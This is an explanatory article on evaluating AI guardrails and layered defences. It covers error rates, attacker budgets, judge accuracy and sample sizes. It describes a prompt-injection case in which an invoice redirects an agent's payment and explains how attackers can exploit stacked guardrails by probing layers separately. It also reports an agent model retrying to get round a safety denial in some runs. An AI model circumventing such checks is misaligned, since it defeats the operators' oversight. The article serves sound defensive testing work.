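# Testing AI guardrails on new kinds of harm, long agent runs and stacked defences

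## What guardrails are and where they sit in an AI system

A guardrail is a check outside an AI model that allows, blocks or escalates a user's request, the model's answer, or an action the model proposes. Companies that run large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, use guardrails mainly against serious misuse, such as requests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Many of these models now work as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, so companies also use guardrails to catch harmful actions that no user asked for. A written policy defines what each guardrail should block.

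Developers build guardrails from the harms and attacks they already know about. It is harder to tell how well these guardrails work against other harms and attacks, and the usual test scores do not measure this.

### The path of a request

Suppose an employee asks an office agent to read a supplier's invoice and pay it if it matches the order. An input guardrail checks the request before it reaches the model and lets it through because it is harmless. The model then opens the invoice, which contains a line telling the agent to pay a different account. Security researchers call this prompt injection, which is text from an outside source that acts on the model as if it were a legitimate instruction. The input guardrail can catch it only if the system also runs that check on documents and tool results.

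If the planted line works, the model proposes a payment to the wrong account. An action guardrail checks the proposed tool call, here the payee and the amount, before the software executes it. It can allow the payment, block it, or hold it for a person's approval. After the task, the model writes a message about what it did, and an output guardrail checks that message before the user sees it. In a chatbot the output check is often the last automatic defence, but for this agent it comes too late to stop the payment.

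Human review is slow and expensive, so people look at only a small share of cases. OpenAI may send accounts that reach set risk thresholds to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a human reviewer (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

An output check can run after the model finishes its answer, which makes the user wait, or during generation, which means scoring unfinished sentences. Qwen (2025), Alibaba's AI model team, released versions of its Qwen3Guard guardrail for both approaches. The version that scores each token (a word or part of a word) as the model produces it is slightly less accurate than the one that classifies finished text.

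### The main kinds of guardrail

Pattern rules are the simplest kind of guardrail. They match text against a list of words or expressions, or apply a simple statistical test. They are fast and easy to inspect, but they cover only a narrow range of attacks. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety measures), gives the example of filters that reject text a language model rates as highly improbable. These filters work against attacks that add unreadable strings to a prompt but do little against attacks written in fluent prose.

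Trained classifiers learn the boundary between safe and unsafe content from labelled examples. Qwen3Guard was trained on more than 1.19 million of them, under a policy with nine categories of unsafe content. Some of the examples pair a harmful prompt with a harmless one in nearly the same words, so that the classifier does not learn to treat an ordinary verb as a sign of danger. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) cites work by Li and Liu in which guardrail models made this kind of mistake, flagging harmless prompts for containing words such as "ignore" or "system".

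A language-model judge is a general model that receives the policy and the text to be reviewed in its prompt and returns a verdict. Changing the policy therefore means editing a paragraph instead of retraining a classifier. However, running the judge takes time and computing power, and the text under review can contain instructions aimed at the judge. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a guardrail of roughly this type called Auto-review. A second model assesses certain commands that would run outside the agent's sandbox, the isolated environment where it normally works, and blocks those it finds unsafe. Judges and trained classifiers can overlap. The whole-text version of Qwen3Guard receives its policy as written instructions at every use, but Qwen also trained it specifically for the job.

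Probes are small classifiers that work from a model's activations rather than directly from the text. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes a conversation. Because the model has already computed them, a probe needs little enough extra computation to run on all traffic. However, only someone with access to the model's internals can use a probe, and it does not carry over to the next model. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because the patterns differ.

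Any guardrail can only act on the information its designers give it. A guardrail that reads each message separately cannot detect a plan that someone spreads over twenty messages, and one that reads messages but not tool calls would have missed the payment to the wrong account.

### Guardrails and trained refusals

Most people who have had a chatbot refuse a request have seen a refusal that the model learned in training, not a guardrail. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so the refusal is part of the model. A guardrail is separate, so a company can tighten, loosen or remove it without changing the model.

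Anthropic's current products show the difference clearly. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

The distinction matters when reading safety scores, because a score for "the model" may or may not include the guardrails. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports a test on harmful requests in seven languages, which the company ran with its production guardrails off. The model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of the requests through the bare programming interface, and to 99.53% on the claude.ai website, where it also receives a system prompt (standing instructions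 from the developer). So a few paragraphs of instructions, which are neither a guardrail nor training, removed about nine tenths of the failures. OpenAI likewise runs its main jailbreak tests on the model alone, and notes that they measure "one layer" of its defences.

### What developers run in 2026

Fable 5.1's defence against cyber misuse has two stages. A probe screens all traffic and passes whatever it flags as related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, which Anthropic trained as a classifier. The results from the probe and the classifier together determine whether a request is blocked. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the conversation continues. A tester who counts every answer as a miss would therefore count these blocked requests as misses too.

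GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, uses a similar two-stage system to guard against biological, chemical and cyber misuse. Fast classifiers pick out conversations on those topics, and a slower reasoning model checks each response against a list of threats and blocks the high-risk ones. For higher-risk uses, activation classifiers can also pause an answer midway for a further check, after which the system blocks the answer or lets it continue.

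OpenAI also runs a monitor for the model's own misbehaviour, such as deleting or transferring data without permission. The monitor reads the agent's written reasoning, its actions and the conversation, and it can pause or end the work. Because it runs in parallel with the agent, a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. It does not cover one of OpenAI's older programming interfaces. The same model can therefore have different guardrails depending on how a customer connects to it, so a test result applies only to the configuration tested.

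### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most guardrails produce a score and compare it with a threshold. Take a request x and an answer y. The input guardrail gives the request a score u(x), the output guardrail gives the exchange a score v(x, y), and higher scores mean a more likely breach of the policy. With thresholds α and β, the simple pipeline is:

**release y only if u(x) < α and v(x, y) < β**

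Either guardrail can block the answer on its own. An attack succeeds when the answer is harmful and both scores are below their thresholds. This extends Wang and colleagues' condition for one guardrail to two. If the thresholds stay the same, adding another such guardrail can only reduce misses, and it can only increase false alarms.

In the two-stage systems at Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, the first stage only selects which exchanges the second stage checks, so a harmful exchange that the first stage misses never reaches the more careful check. The sensible design is a first stage that flags generously and a second stage that clears most of what was flagged.

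The basic error rates come from counting four outcomes. Here are invented results for a guardrail on 1,000 test cases:

| | Guardrail blocks | Guardrail allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should be blocked | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Acceptable | 16 | 784 | 800 |

The guardrail misses 20 of the 200 harmful requests, a miss rate of 10%, and blocks 16 of the 800 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 2%. Harmful requests are far rarer than one in five in live traffic, so most blocks there could be mistakes even at these rates. Lowering the threshold makes the guardrail block more, so misses might fall to 10 (5%) while false alarms rise to 64 (8%). Each threshold is an operating point, and a miss rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same point.

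The attack success rate is the share of harmful goals for which an attacker gets a harmful result from the system under test. Suppose the 200 harmful cases are 200 separate goals, with one attempt at each. The guardrail lets 20 attempts through, and the model itself refuses 12 of those. The other eight succeed, so the attack success rate is 4%, although the guardrail missed 10%. The rate rises with more attempts per goal, so it is nearly impossible to interpret without the number of attempts. When the security company Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra against prompt injection, it estimated an 8.5% chance of at least one success within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

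Real systems show the same trade-off between misses and false alarms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, ran a set of biology requests against the safeguarded versions of both OpenAI models. Astra failed to refuse 17.1% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal, down from 33.8% for Sol, but it refused 4.7% of the benign ones, up from 1%. These figures count the model's own refusals as well as the guardrails' blocks. With only one operating point for each system, it is impossible to tell whether Astra's safeguards are better at separating harmful from benign requests or simply stricter.

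Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1's cyber guardrails and accepted that they would block some benign work. It moved in the other direction for biology in August 2026, with an update that cut the number of biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The drop suggests fewer false alarms, but it does not show how many harmful requests the guardrails miss, which has to be measured separately on such requests.

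Choosing the better setting for each test set can also inflate a guardrail's published average. Qwen3Guard sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, and users choose between a strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, and a loose mode, which lets it through. For the largest model, Qwen reports an average F1 score of 90.0 on seven English sets of prompts, using whichever mode did better on each set. (F1 combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of flags that were right; 100 is perfect.) On one set the strict mode scored 91.4 and the loose mode 76.0, and on another the strict mode scored 68.9 and the loose mode 82.8. Someone deploying the guardrail has to pick a mode before the traffic arrives, and either mode alone averages about 86 over the seven sets, slightly below the 87.0 that Qwen lists for a competing guardrail, PolyGuard.

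### Why a good score may not carry over

Developers often test a guardrail on data held out from the same collection they trained it on, so the test cases resemble the training cases and scores come out high. Akinrele and Gowda compared several types of prompt-injection detector, from word-based models to neural networks, on familiar and unfamiliar datasets. Neural networks did best overall, but no detector was best on every dataset, and a simple word-based model was competitive on one built around difficult harmless prompts. The choice of threshold also mattered, because a detector can rank harmful prompts above harmless ones most of the time and still miss many at the threshold that a low false alarm rate requires. Akinrele and Gowda argue that how many harmful prompts a detector catches at a low false alarm rate is what matters in deployment. They are surely right, since operators will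 turn off a guardrail that blocks too many ordinary users.

A guardrail's good test score may not hold when the cases change, an opponent adapts, or the setting changes. These problems need different tests, though people tend to group them together as a lack of "robustness".

The cases a guardrail has to judge can change. Users may start writing in another language, or a kind of harm may appear that nobody considered when collecting the training data. The policy can also change. Fable 5.1's guardrails allow users to search for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's did not, so blocking such a search was correct in Fable 5 but is a false alarm in Fable 5.1. None of these changes is a reaction to the guardrail, so it has a definite miss rate on the new cases, which testers can estimate by collecting a sample, labelling it and counting the misses.

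When an attacker adapts, the test cases depend on the guardrail, because the attacker searches for inputs that get past it. Wang and colleagues define the attacker's aim as the highest achievable probability, over all possible prompts, that the model gives the harmful answer. A miss rate is an average over a sample, so it can be low even when the worst case is very bad. Testers can instead measure how far a capable attacker gets with a stated budget. In Anthropic's internal version of this test, an attacking model gets 400 calls to the guarded system, learns when a block has occurred, and can rewind the conversation to try something else.

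A fix for a known attack belongs in the same category. In July 2026 Anthropic brought back Fable 5 with a new classifier, after a jailbreak technique had led the US government to impose export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the classifier blocks that technique "in over 99% of cases". This figure covers only one technique, which the defenders already knew. It does not measure how often attackers succeed with the other techniques they will try once this one is blocked.

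A guardrail that does well on single chat messages may be used in an agent that takes fifty steps to finish a task. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, and the errors are independent, it will interrupt about 40% of harmless runs. Agents also respond to being blocked. In a test that began just after Auto-review had rejected a command, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the denial in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying something similar, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Testing Auto-review on a list of commands would not have revealed this difference, because that kind of test doesn't cover what the agent does after a denial.

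Combining guardrails is another change of setting. If two guardrails each miss 10% of harmful cases, together they will miss 1% if their misses are unrelated and 10% if they miss the same cases. No test of either one alone can show which is true.

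## Deciding what the test must show

A guardrail test gives a useful number only if the testers first fix the exact system, the policy, the harm they want to prevent, the attacker's knowledge and budget, and the result that would count as failure. If they leave any of these open until they see the results, they can easily settle it in the guardrail's favour, much as Qwen did by using the better mode for each test set.

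### The exact system

The system under test is the model together with its guardrails, their thresholds, any tools the model can use, and the access tier, meaning the permissions and safeguards that each class of customer gets. For AI agents used in biology, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends testing the agent and its tools together, not just the base model. That includes checking whether people can interrupt the agent or recover from an action that went wrong.

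Changing one part of a system can reverse the test result. In *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio (2026) tested several configurations of the same OpenAI model on requests for help evading DNA-order screening. With the biology classifiers off, an early version refused 2.1% of the requests. With full production safeguards, the system refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. Anyone who tested only the production system would have recorded 100% refusal before and after the update, and missed the weakness. The weakness mattered because, as SecureBio points out, attackers might get past the classifiers, and OpenAI might disable them for trusted customers.

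The specification also needs a date, because the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) followed models from early October to early November 2026. Most barely changed, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of benign biology prompts to about 57%, so an October figure for its false alarms would have been out of date within weeks.

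Bhuvana Sudarshan and Luca Righetti build a wider proposal on this point in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026), a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. They recommend that developers judge safeguards for each major deployment configuration instead of once per model, and report how easily an attacker can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs after a bypass. They also recommend stricter requirements as the model becomes more useful for biological misuse.

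According to Sudarshan and Righetti, current tests concentrate on model-level safeguards and leave out other parts of the stack, including access controls and monitoring after release. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) groups monitoring and access control as deployment-level safeguards. Both need their own tests. Testers could measure how often access control lets an unqualified applicant into the trusted tier and how long monitoring staff take to notice and close an abusive account, neither of which can be measured with a collection of harmful prompts.

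Sudarshan and Righetti sketch composite "safeguard levels" for judging whether a deployment's safeguards are adequate against different threat actors. Tying the level to an attacker is a good idea, since safeguards that stop a curious amateur may not stop a well-funded group. But a composite can hide a weak point, depending on how it combines its parts. If an attacker can choose between jailbreaking the public product and lying on an application for the trusted tier, the easier route should set the level, because averaging the two would be misleading.

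Testing every configuration in full would be expensive, so companies will be tempted to test the public one and assume that the rest are similar. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, found that evaluations had largely focused on standard external deployment and that trusted access programmes got less consistent attention. Those programmes should get more attention than standard deployment if they come with fewer guardrails.

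### The policy and the harm

The right verdict under a policy can depend on who is asking. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark has 542 biology prompts in three tiers. SecureBio thinks developers should restrict the most dangerous topics, open the middle tier to verified researchers, and open the lowest to everyone. Under that policy, a guardrail should allow an answer to a middle-tier prompt if the user is a verified researcher but block it if the user is anonymous. A test set with one fixed label per prompt cannot capture this difference, so the specification also has to state the user's status.

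Testers should describe the harm separately from the policy. Suppose a shop's guardrail policy covers only cash refunds, and its agent gives store credit to a dishonest customer. The guardrail has applied its policy correctly, but the shop has still lost money. The remedy is to rewrite the policy, whereas a guardrail that lets through an improper cash refund may need retraining or a different threshold. If testers describe the harm by its outcome, such as "someone receives value they are not entitled to", graders can recognise both failures and distinguish between them.

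Failures also differ in severity. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has proposed rating jailbreaks by the capability they provide, their scope and how easy they are to use. The proposal is modelled on CVSS, the scoring system security teams use for software flaws. An attack success rate counts a trick that wins one customer an extra $10 the same as one that works on any account. Testers who care about this difference need to choose a severity scale before they see the failures.

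### The attacker

The threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they want, what they can see and what resources they have. For a chatbot, the attacker is usually the user. For an agent, it may be an outsider, as with the doctored invoice, and some harmful actions involve no attacker.

The choice of attacker can matter more than the choice of guardrail. Wang and colleagues tried nine attack methods on Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta. Without a guardrail, attacks succeeded between 2% and 91% of the time, depending on the method. The guardrail with the best average was the version of GuardReasoner that reads only the user's input, which cut average attack success to 13.5%. That average describes the individual results poorly, because three of the methods never succeeded, while an automated attack that adapts over several turns still succeeded 92% of the time.

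An attacker's budget often comes down to the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, then over k attempts:

**chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists a 5.7% chance of breaking Google's Gemini 4 Neon on chemical misuse within one attempt. By the formula, that is 44% over ten attempts. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says sophisticated attackers succeed around half the time when they get ten attempts, so the two results are close when compared over the same number of attempts, though they come from different tests. The formula is only a rough guide. Some goals fail on every attempt, which makes the true figure lower, and attackers who learn from each refusal make it higher. Testers should therefore run the full number of attempts instead of extrapolating from one.

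A budget can also be measured in working hours or money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, compares models by how much a reliable jailbreak would cost an attacker.

What the attacker can see matters most when there are several guardrails. Suppose an attack must get past an input guardrail and an output guardrail, and one wording in a hundred gets past each. If their failures are unrelated and the attacker sees only a general refusal, finding a wording that works takes about 10,000 tries. Now suppose the attacker can query each guardrail separately, and can adjust one part of the prompt for the input guardrail and another for the output guardrail. Each part takes about 100 tries, or 200 in all. This is close to the attacker's best case, because real guardrails can rarely be handled so separately, and a change that helps with one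 may hurt with the other. Still, letting the attacker query each guardrail separately can remove most of a stack's advantage over a single guardrail.

An attacker may be able to query a layer separately without the company's permission. Anyone can download Qwen3Guard, for instance, and try unlimited prompts on a private copy. An attacker can get similar information from a refusal that reveals which layer acted, because it shows which part of the attack to change. The wording of the refusal, an error code or the time the refusal takes to arrive can all reveal the layer.

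The main test should give the attacker the access that real attackers have. A second test, in which the attacker also learns each layer's verdict, is worth running too. If attacks succeed far more often in the second test, the stack depends on keeping those verdicts secret, and the company should find that out before an attacker does. Testers should report the second result separately because it doesn't estimate risk in the live product.

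### Security, efficiency and utility

A guardrail that blocks every request has a miss rate of zero. To prevent this kind of empty success, Wang and colleagues propose measuring guardrails on security, efficiency and utility together. Their framework has five measures:

| Aim | Measure | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Attack success rate | Share of attacks that get past the guardrail and produce a harmful answer |
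| Security | Pass-guardrail rate | Share of attacks that the guardrail lets through |
| Efficiency | Extra delay | Average response time with the guardrail, minus the time without it |
| Efficiency | Extra memory | Peak graphics-processor memory with the guardrail, minus the peak without it |
| Utility | False alarm rate | Share of benign requests that the guardrail blocks |

The two security measures separate the guardrail's effect from the model's. When Llama Guard, a guardrail from Meta, read only the input, it let through 95% of a set of harmful prompts in Bengali. Only 4.4% of those prompts led to a harmful answer, but the figure was the same with no guardrail, so the low rate came from the model's own refusals. Someone who saw only the attack success rate might credit the guardrail and wrongly expect the same protection after moving it to a model that refuses less.

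The delay a guardrail adds depends on where it runs. Most of the guardrails tested added no more than about half a second, and some input guardrails saved time because the model doesn't write an answer to a request they block. The false alarm rate depends heavily on which benign requests the testers use. One version of a guardrail called SelfDefend wrongly blocked 22.1% of a set of harmless prompts chosen because they look dangerous. On a set of ordinary instructions, the highest rate for any guardrail was 8.3%. A limit on false alarms is therefore of little use unless testers specify the traffic it applies to.

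Wang and colleagues also combine the measures into one score by rescaling each from 0 to 1, with 1 as the best, and taking the average. This is the weakest part of the framework. Perplexity Filter, which rejects improbable text, let through 96% of attacks and left the attack success rate at 23.9%, compared with 23.7% for the unguarded model. Yet it ranked ninth of the 13 guardrails, above both versions of GuardReasoner, because it was fast and raised few false alarms. GuardReasoner's input version, which had the lowest attack success rate, came last. Speed should not make up for a failure to block attacks, so it is better to set a separate limit for each measure and require the system to meet them all.

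### The result that counts as failure

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says evaluators need to choose metrics and set thresholds for a given level of risk, so that decisions about release and access can be openly based on the results. Without a threshold, a company can describe a 6% attack success rate as encouraging.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a working example, FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards against a designated set of readily accessible jailbreaks. It covers offensive hacking and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Several frontier models do not meet it. Because the standard names both the harms and the attacks, outsiders can check whether a developer complies. But a developer could patch the designated jailbreaks and leave its model vulnerable to others, so passing is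 only a minimum, and testers need further criteria for attacks and harms that are not on the list.

One way to choose a limit is to work back from the loss that would be tolerable. The Frontier Model Forum describes early efforts to turn safeguard tests into estimates of residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. The estimates account for each control, how the controls work together, and the security of the surrounding infrastructure. They are much easier to make for a shop that gives refunds than for biological weapons, where they are very uncertain because nobody knows how many people will try or how much help they need.

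### A specification for a refund agent

A hypothetical online shop has a customer-service agent that can look up orders and issue refunds. The agent handles 10,000 acceptable conversations a week, and the shop's staff can sort out about 100 that the guardrails wrongly block or hold. That gives a false alarm budget of 1%. The shop also expects about 500 people a week to try for an improper refund, worth $60 on average. If it can tolerate losing $1,500 a week, no more than 25 of them can succeed, so the limit on the attack success rate is 5%.

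| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| System | The public chat agent with an input guardrail on messages and attachments, an action guardrail on tool calls, and an output guardrail on replies. Versions and thresholds stay fixed during the test. Staff handle refunds above $200. |
| Policy | Refund only the account holder, to the original payment method, up to the price paid, within 30 days of delivery or for a recorded fault. Give no other credit, and share order details only with the account holder. |
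| Harm | Someone receives value they are not entitled to, or sees another customer's data. |
| Attacker | A customer, or an outsider who can plant text in an attachment. The attacker sees only the agent's replies, cannot query guardrails separately, and has ten attempts per goal. |
| False alarm budget | The guardrails together block or hold at most 1% of acceptable conversations, drawn from ordinary shop traffic. |
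| Delay | The guardrails add at most one second to the average reply. |
| Unseen harms | For each kind of harm absent from the guardrails' training and tuning, the layers together miss at most 10% of cases. |
| Long runs | In harmful runs of 30 steps or more, the layers together miss at most 5%. A block that comes after the harm counts as a miss. Acceptable runs of this length also stay within the 1% budget. |
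| Stack | On the kinds of harm the guardrails were built for, the layers together miss at most 2% of cases. The attacker succeeds on at most 5% of goals. |
| Verdict | The system fails if any error rate could plausibly be above its limit, judged by the upper end of its 95% confidence interval. |

The false alarm budget applies to whole conversations because that is what customers experience. If a conversation involves 12 separate checks with independent errors, each can raise a false alarm only about once in 1,200 times. Long conversations have more checks, so they must meet the budget separately.

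The limit for unseen harms is looser because the builders had no examples to work from. It applies to each kind of harm separately, so good results on nine kinds cannot hide a complete failure on the tenth.

The stack has two limits because it can meet one without meeting the other. If the layers miss 2% of single attempts and the model never refuses, an attacker with ten independent attempts would succeed about 18% of the time. The shop could improve the guardrails, or it could send an account to staff after two or three blocked attempts, which would give the attacker fewer tries. The second option is cheaper, but the shop would have to change the attacker line of the specification and check that people cannot get more tries simply by opening new accounts.

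If the shop gives its own staff the same agent, with a refund ceiling of $2,000 and no input guardrail, that is another configuration and needs its own specification. The likely attacker is someone with a stolen staff login, and a single successful attack could cost ten times as much. Testers would learn very little about this risk from the public agent's results.

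## Judging outcomes and choosing sample sizes

The refund shop's specification sets limits of 1% to 10% on different kinds of error. To check these limits, testers have to decide whether each case ended in harm, and they need enough cases to rule out a lucky result.

### Deciding whether harm occurred

For an agent, the most direct method is to check what changed in its environment. After each test conversation, a script can compare the shop's payment records with its policy and flag any refund the policy does not allow. If the money moved, the attack succeeded, even if the agent apologised and refused in its reply. These checks take little compute and give the same answer every time, but they find only the harms that someone thought to check for. Payment records would not show, for example, that the agent had read out another customer's address. Checking only the final state can also miss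 harm that somebody later reversed, so the script should check the log of actions too.

When the harm is in the text, someone has to read it, and the result depends on how they define harm. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's labellers counted a response as harmful only if it gave specific, usable help with the attacker's original goal. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of language-model judges, scored willingness to comply, so malicious code counted as harmful even if it would not run. A willing but useless answer to a criminal request could therefore count as a successful attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* and a failed one in *AI Security Leaderboard*.

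People also disagree even when they share a definition. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) had nine reviewers label the same 40 responses for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test from the industry consortium MLCommons. Agreement on the final verdict was high, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It was much lower on the two scores used to reach that verdict, at 0.54 for whether the response treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable and 0.63 for whether it gave practical help. Only one reviewer labelled each of the remaining responses, so the reliability of those labels is unknown.

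In large tests, a language-model judge scores most of the outputs after the run and is not part of the system's defences. The judge should not be the same model as any guardrail under test, because text that fools the guardrail would probably fool the judge too, and the test would record the guardrail's misses as safe answers.

### How judge errors distort a result

Let θ be the true share of harmful responses, m the share of harmful responses that the judge misses, and f the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. On average, the judge will report a harmful share of:

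**p = θ(1 − m) + (1 − θ)f**

Suppose the judge misses 20% of harmful responses and flags 3% of safe ones. If 2% of responses are harmful, it will flag about 4.5%, more than twice the true rate. If 50% are harmful, it will flag 41.5%. Judge errors therefore tend to make very safe systems look less safe than they are and very unsafe ones look safer.

MLCommons used a group of language models as its judge and checked it against 859 responses that people had labelled. The judge missed 16.4% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Maple and colleagues had tuned it to miss as little harm as possible, which tends to increase false flags. They warn that the benchmark's absolute rates are not precise.

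A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses as harmful should report a harmful rate of at least 37.9%, even for a perfectly safe system, but the benchmark's overall rates were 11.08% without attacks and 18.65% with them. The judge's error rates on the full benchmark must therefore differ from those on the labelled sample. The sample came from only 15 underlying requests, all in attacked form, and may have been unusually hard to judge. MLCommons relies on grades relative to a reference model, which cancel errors that affect every model equally but not errors that depend on a model's style or on the attack. Judge error is one possible explanation for why three of the eight models appeared safer under attack than without it.

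FAR.AI's judge tended to make the opposite mistake, missing harmful responses. It flagged a response only if that response passed three tests, for compliance, relevance and harmful content. *AI Security Leaderboard* compares the judge's verdicts with human labels on 600 responses. The judge flagged 2.3% of the safe responses (8 of 354) but missed 23.6% of the harmful ones (58 of 246). The miss rate ranged from 11.4% for cyber requests to 33% for biology.

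Those figures use revised labels. With the original labels, the judge appeared to miss 28.5% and wrongly flag 2.9%. Reviewers then relabelled the 84 responses on which the judge and the original labeller disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and agreed with the judge on 18 of them. Blind review was a sensible precaution, but relabelling just the disagreements could only improve the judge's score, because it didn't correct any response that the judge and the labeller had both got wrong.

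FAR.AI's sampling method also affects the measured miss rate. For the two models that attacks often broke, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it picked roughly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses. Reviewers found harm in 58 of the 206 unflagged ones, or 28%. If the judge flags only a tenth of these models' responses in the full test, that 28% applies to a much larger group, and the judge misses about 72% of all harmful responses, compared with about 24% in the sample. Testers should draw the labelled sample at random or weight it to match the full test. For the other two models in the sample, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, reviewers confirmed no successful attacks, so the sample cannot show how often the judge misses harm in their responses.

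*A Coin Flip for Safety* has a more extreme version of this problem. It collected human labels for 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and people rated only 1,437 of them harmful. On a balanced subset, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. These results are a reason to worry about relying on automatic scores, but they probably understate how well judges do in ordinary use, because the sample left out every response that the first judge had considered safe, including most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right.

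The study is more convincing on repeated attempts. Some attacks generate thousands of responses and stop when a judge flags one, so a recorded success may be the judge's mistake. The refund shop allows ten attempts per goal. If a judge wrongly flags 2.3% of safe responses, and its errors are independent, it will record a false success on about 21% of goals even when the system resists every attack. The shop's limit is 5%, so that system would fail the test. People should confirm every reported success, or the shop should count successes from its payment records.

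### Correcting for judge errors

If testers know the judge's error rates, they can rearrange the formula above to estimate the true share of harmful responses:

**θ = (p − f) / (1 − m − f)**

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the error rates as well as in the test itself.

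Suppose a judge flags 80 of 1,000 responses. On a separate set labelled by people, it misses 20 of 100 harmful responses and flags six of 200 safe ones. The corrected estimate of the harmful share is 6.5%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 10%. Treating the judge as perfect would give 8%, with an interval of 6.5% to 9.8%. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the safe responses, because six false flags are too few to estimate the false-flag rate, f, precisely. Labelling more safe responses would narrow the interval far more than running more tests. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first and using it to decide how to divide the rest of the labelling budget.

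The correction fails if the judge's error rates change between the labelled sample and the test. Applying it to the MLCommons figures gives harmful shares of −59% and −42%, which are obviously wrong. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a less obvious failure when using the same error rates to correct the judge's scores for two models' answers to biology exam questions. The corrected comparison looked reasonable but favoured the weaker model with high confidence.

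The reason was that the judge graded one model's answers much more accurately than the other's. The denominator of the correction, 1 − m − f, measures how well a judge separates good answers from bad, with 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for guessing. One judge scored 0.38 on one model's biology answers and 0.09 on the other's. Dividing by such small numbers magnifies any mismatch. These were exam questions, not harmful requests, but guardrail tests can have the same problem, because a stack that blocks with a fixed message produces very different text from one that hands over to a weaker model. Testers should label a sample from each system they compare.

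No correction can fix the results of a judge that finds no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge used on agents that carry out transactions over several turns. The judge caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns, and in one batch it flagged no failures. The paper argues that a result of zero from such a judge puts no limit on the true failure rate without separate human labels. This is right, because the one-in-five figure counts types of failure, and the judge may catch a smaller share of individual failures.

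### How many cases a test needs

If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − r)^n. For a rate of 1% and 300 cases, that is about 5%. So testers who see no failures in 300 cases can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. More generally, if there are no failures in n cases, the 95% upper bound on the rate is approximately 3/n.

This bound is one-sided. The refund shop's specification uses the upper end of a 95% interval, which is about 1.2% for the same result because the interval leaves 2.5% at each end. A guardrail could pass under one rule and fail under the other, so testers should choose the rule in advance.

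When there are some failures, many people use the observed rate p plus or minus 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). This works badly for rare failures, and with no failures it gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval avoids the problem:

**(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%**

The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses the binomial distribution directly. It covers the true rate at least 95% of the time but is slightly wider. If a guardrail misses 5 of 100 cases, the Wilson interval is 2.2% to 11.2% and the exact interval is 1.6% to 11.3%. Either is fine for most purposes. Under the shop's 10% limit for an unseen kind of harm, this guardrail fails by both because their upper ends exceed 10%, even though its measured miss rate is only 5%.

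Intervals also prevent people from overinterpreting an error rate of zero. FAR.AI's judge wrongly flagged none of the 20 safe biology responses and 7.6% of the safe chemistry ones. With so few biology responses, the Wilson interval for biology has an upper limit of 16.1%, almost the same as for chemistry, so the judge may be no better at biology.

To plan a test, the shop needs to know how many cases it must run for a good system to pass. The middle column below uses the exact interval. The last column uses a standard approximation for a system whose true error rate is half the limit.

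| Limit in the specification | Fewest cases that can pass, with no errors | Cases for a roughly 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
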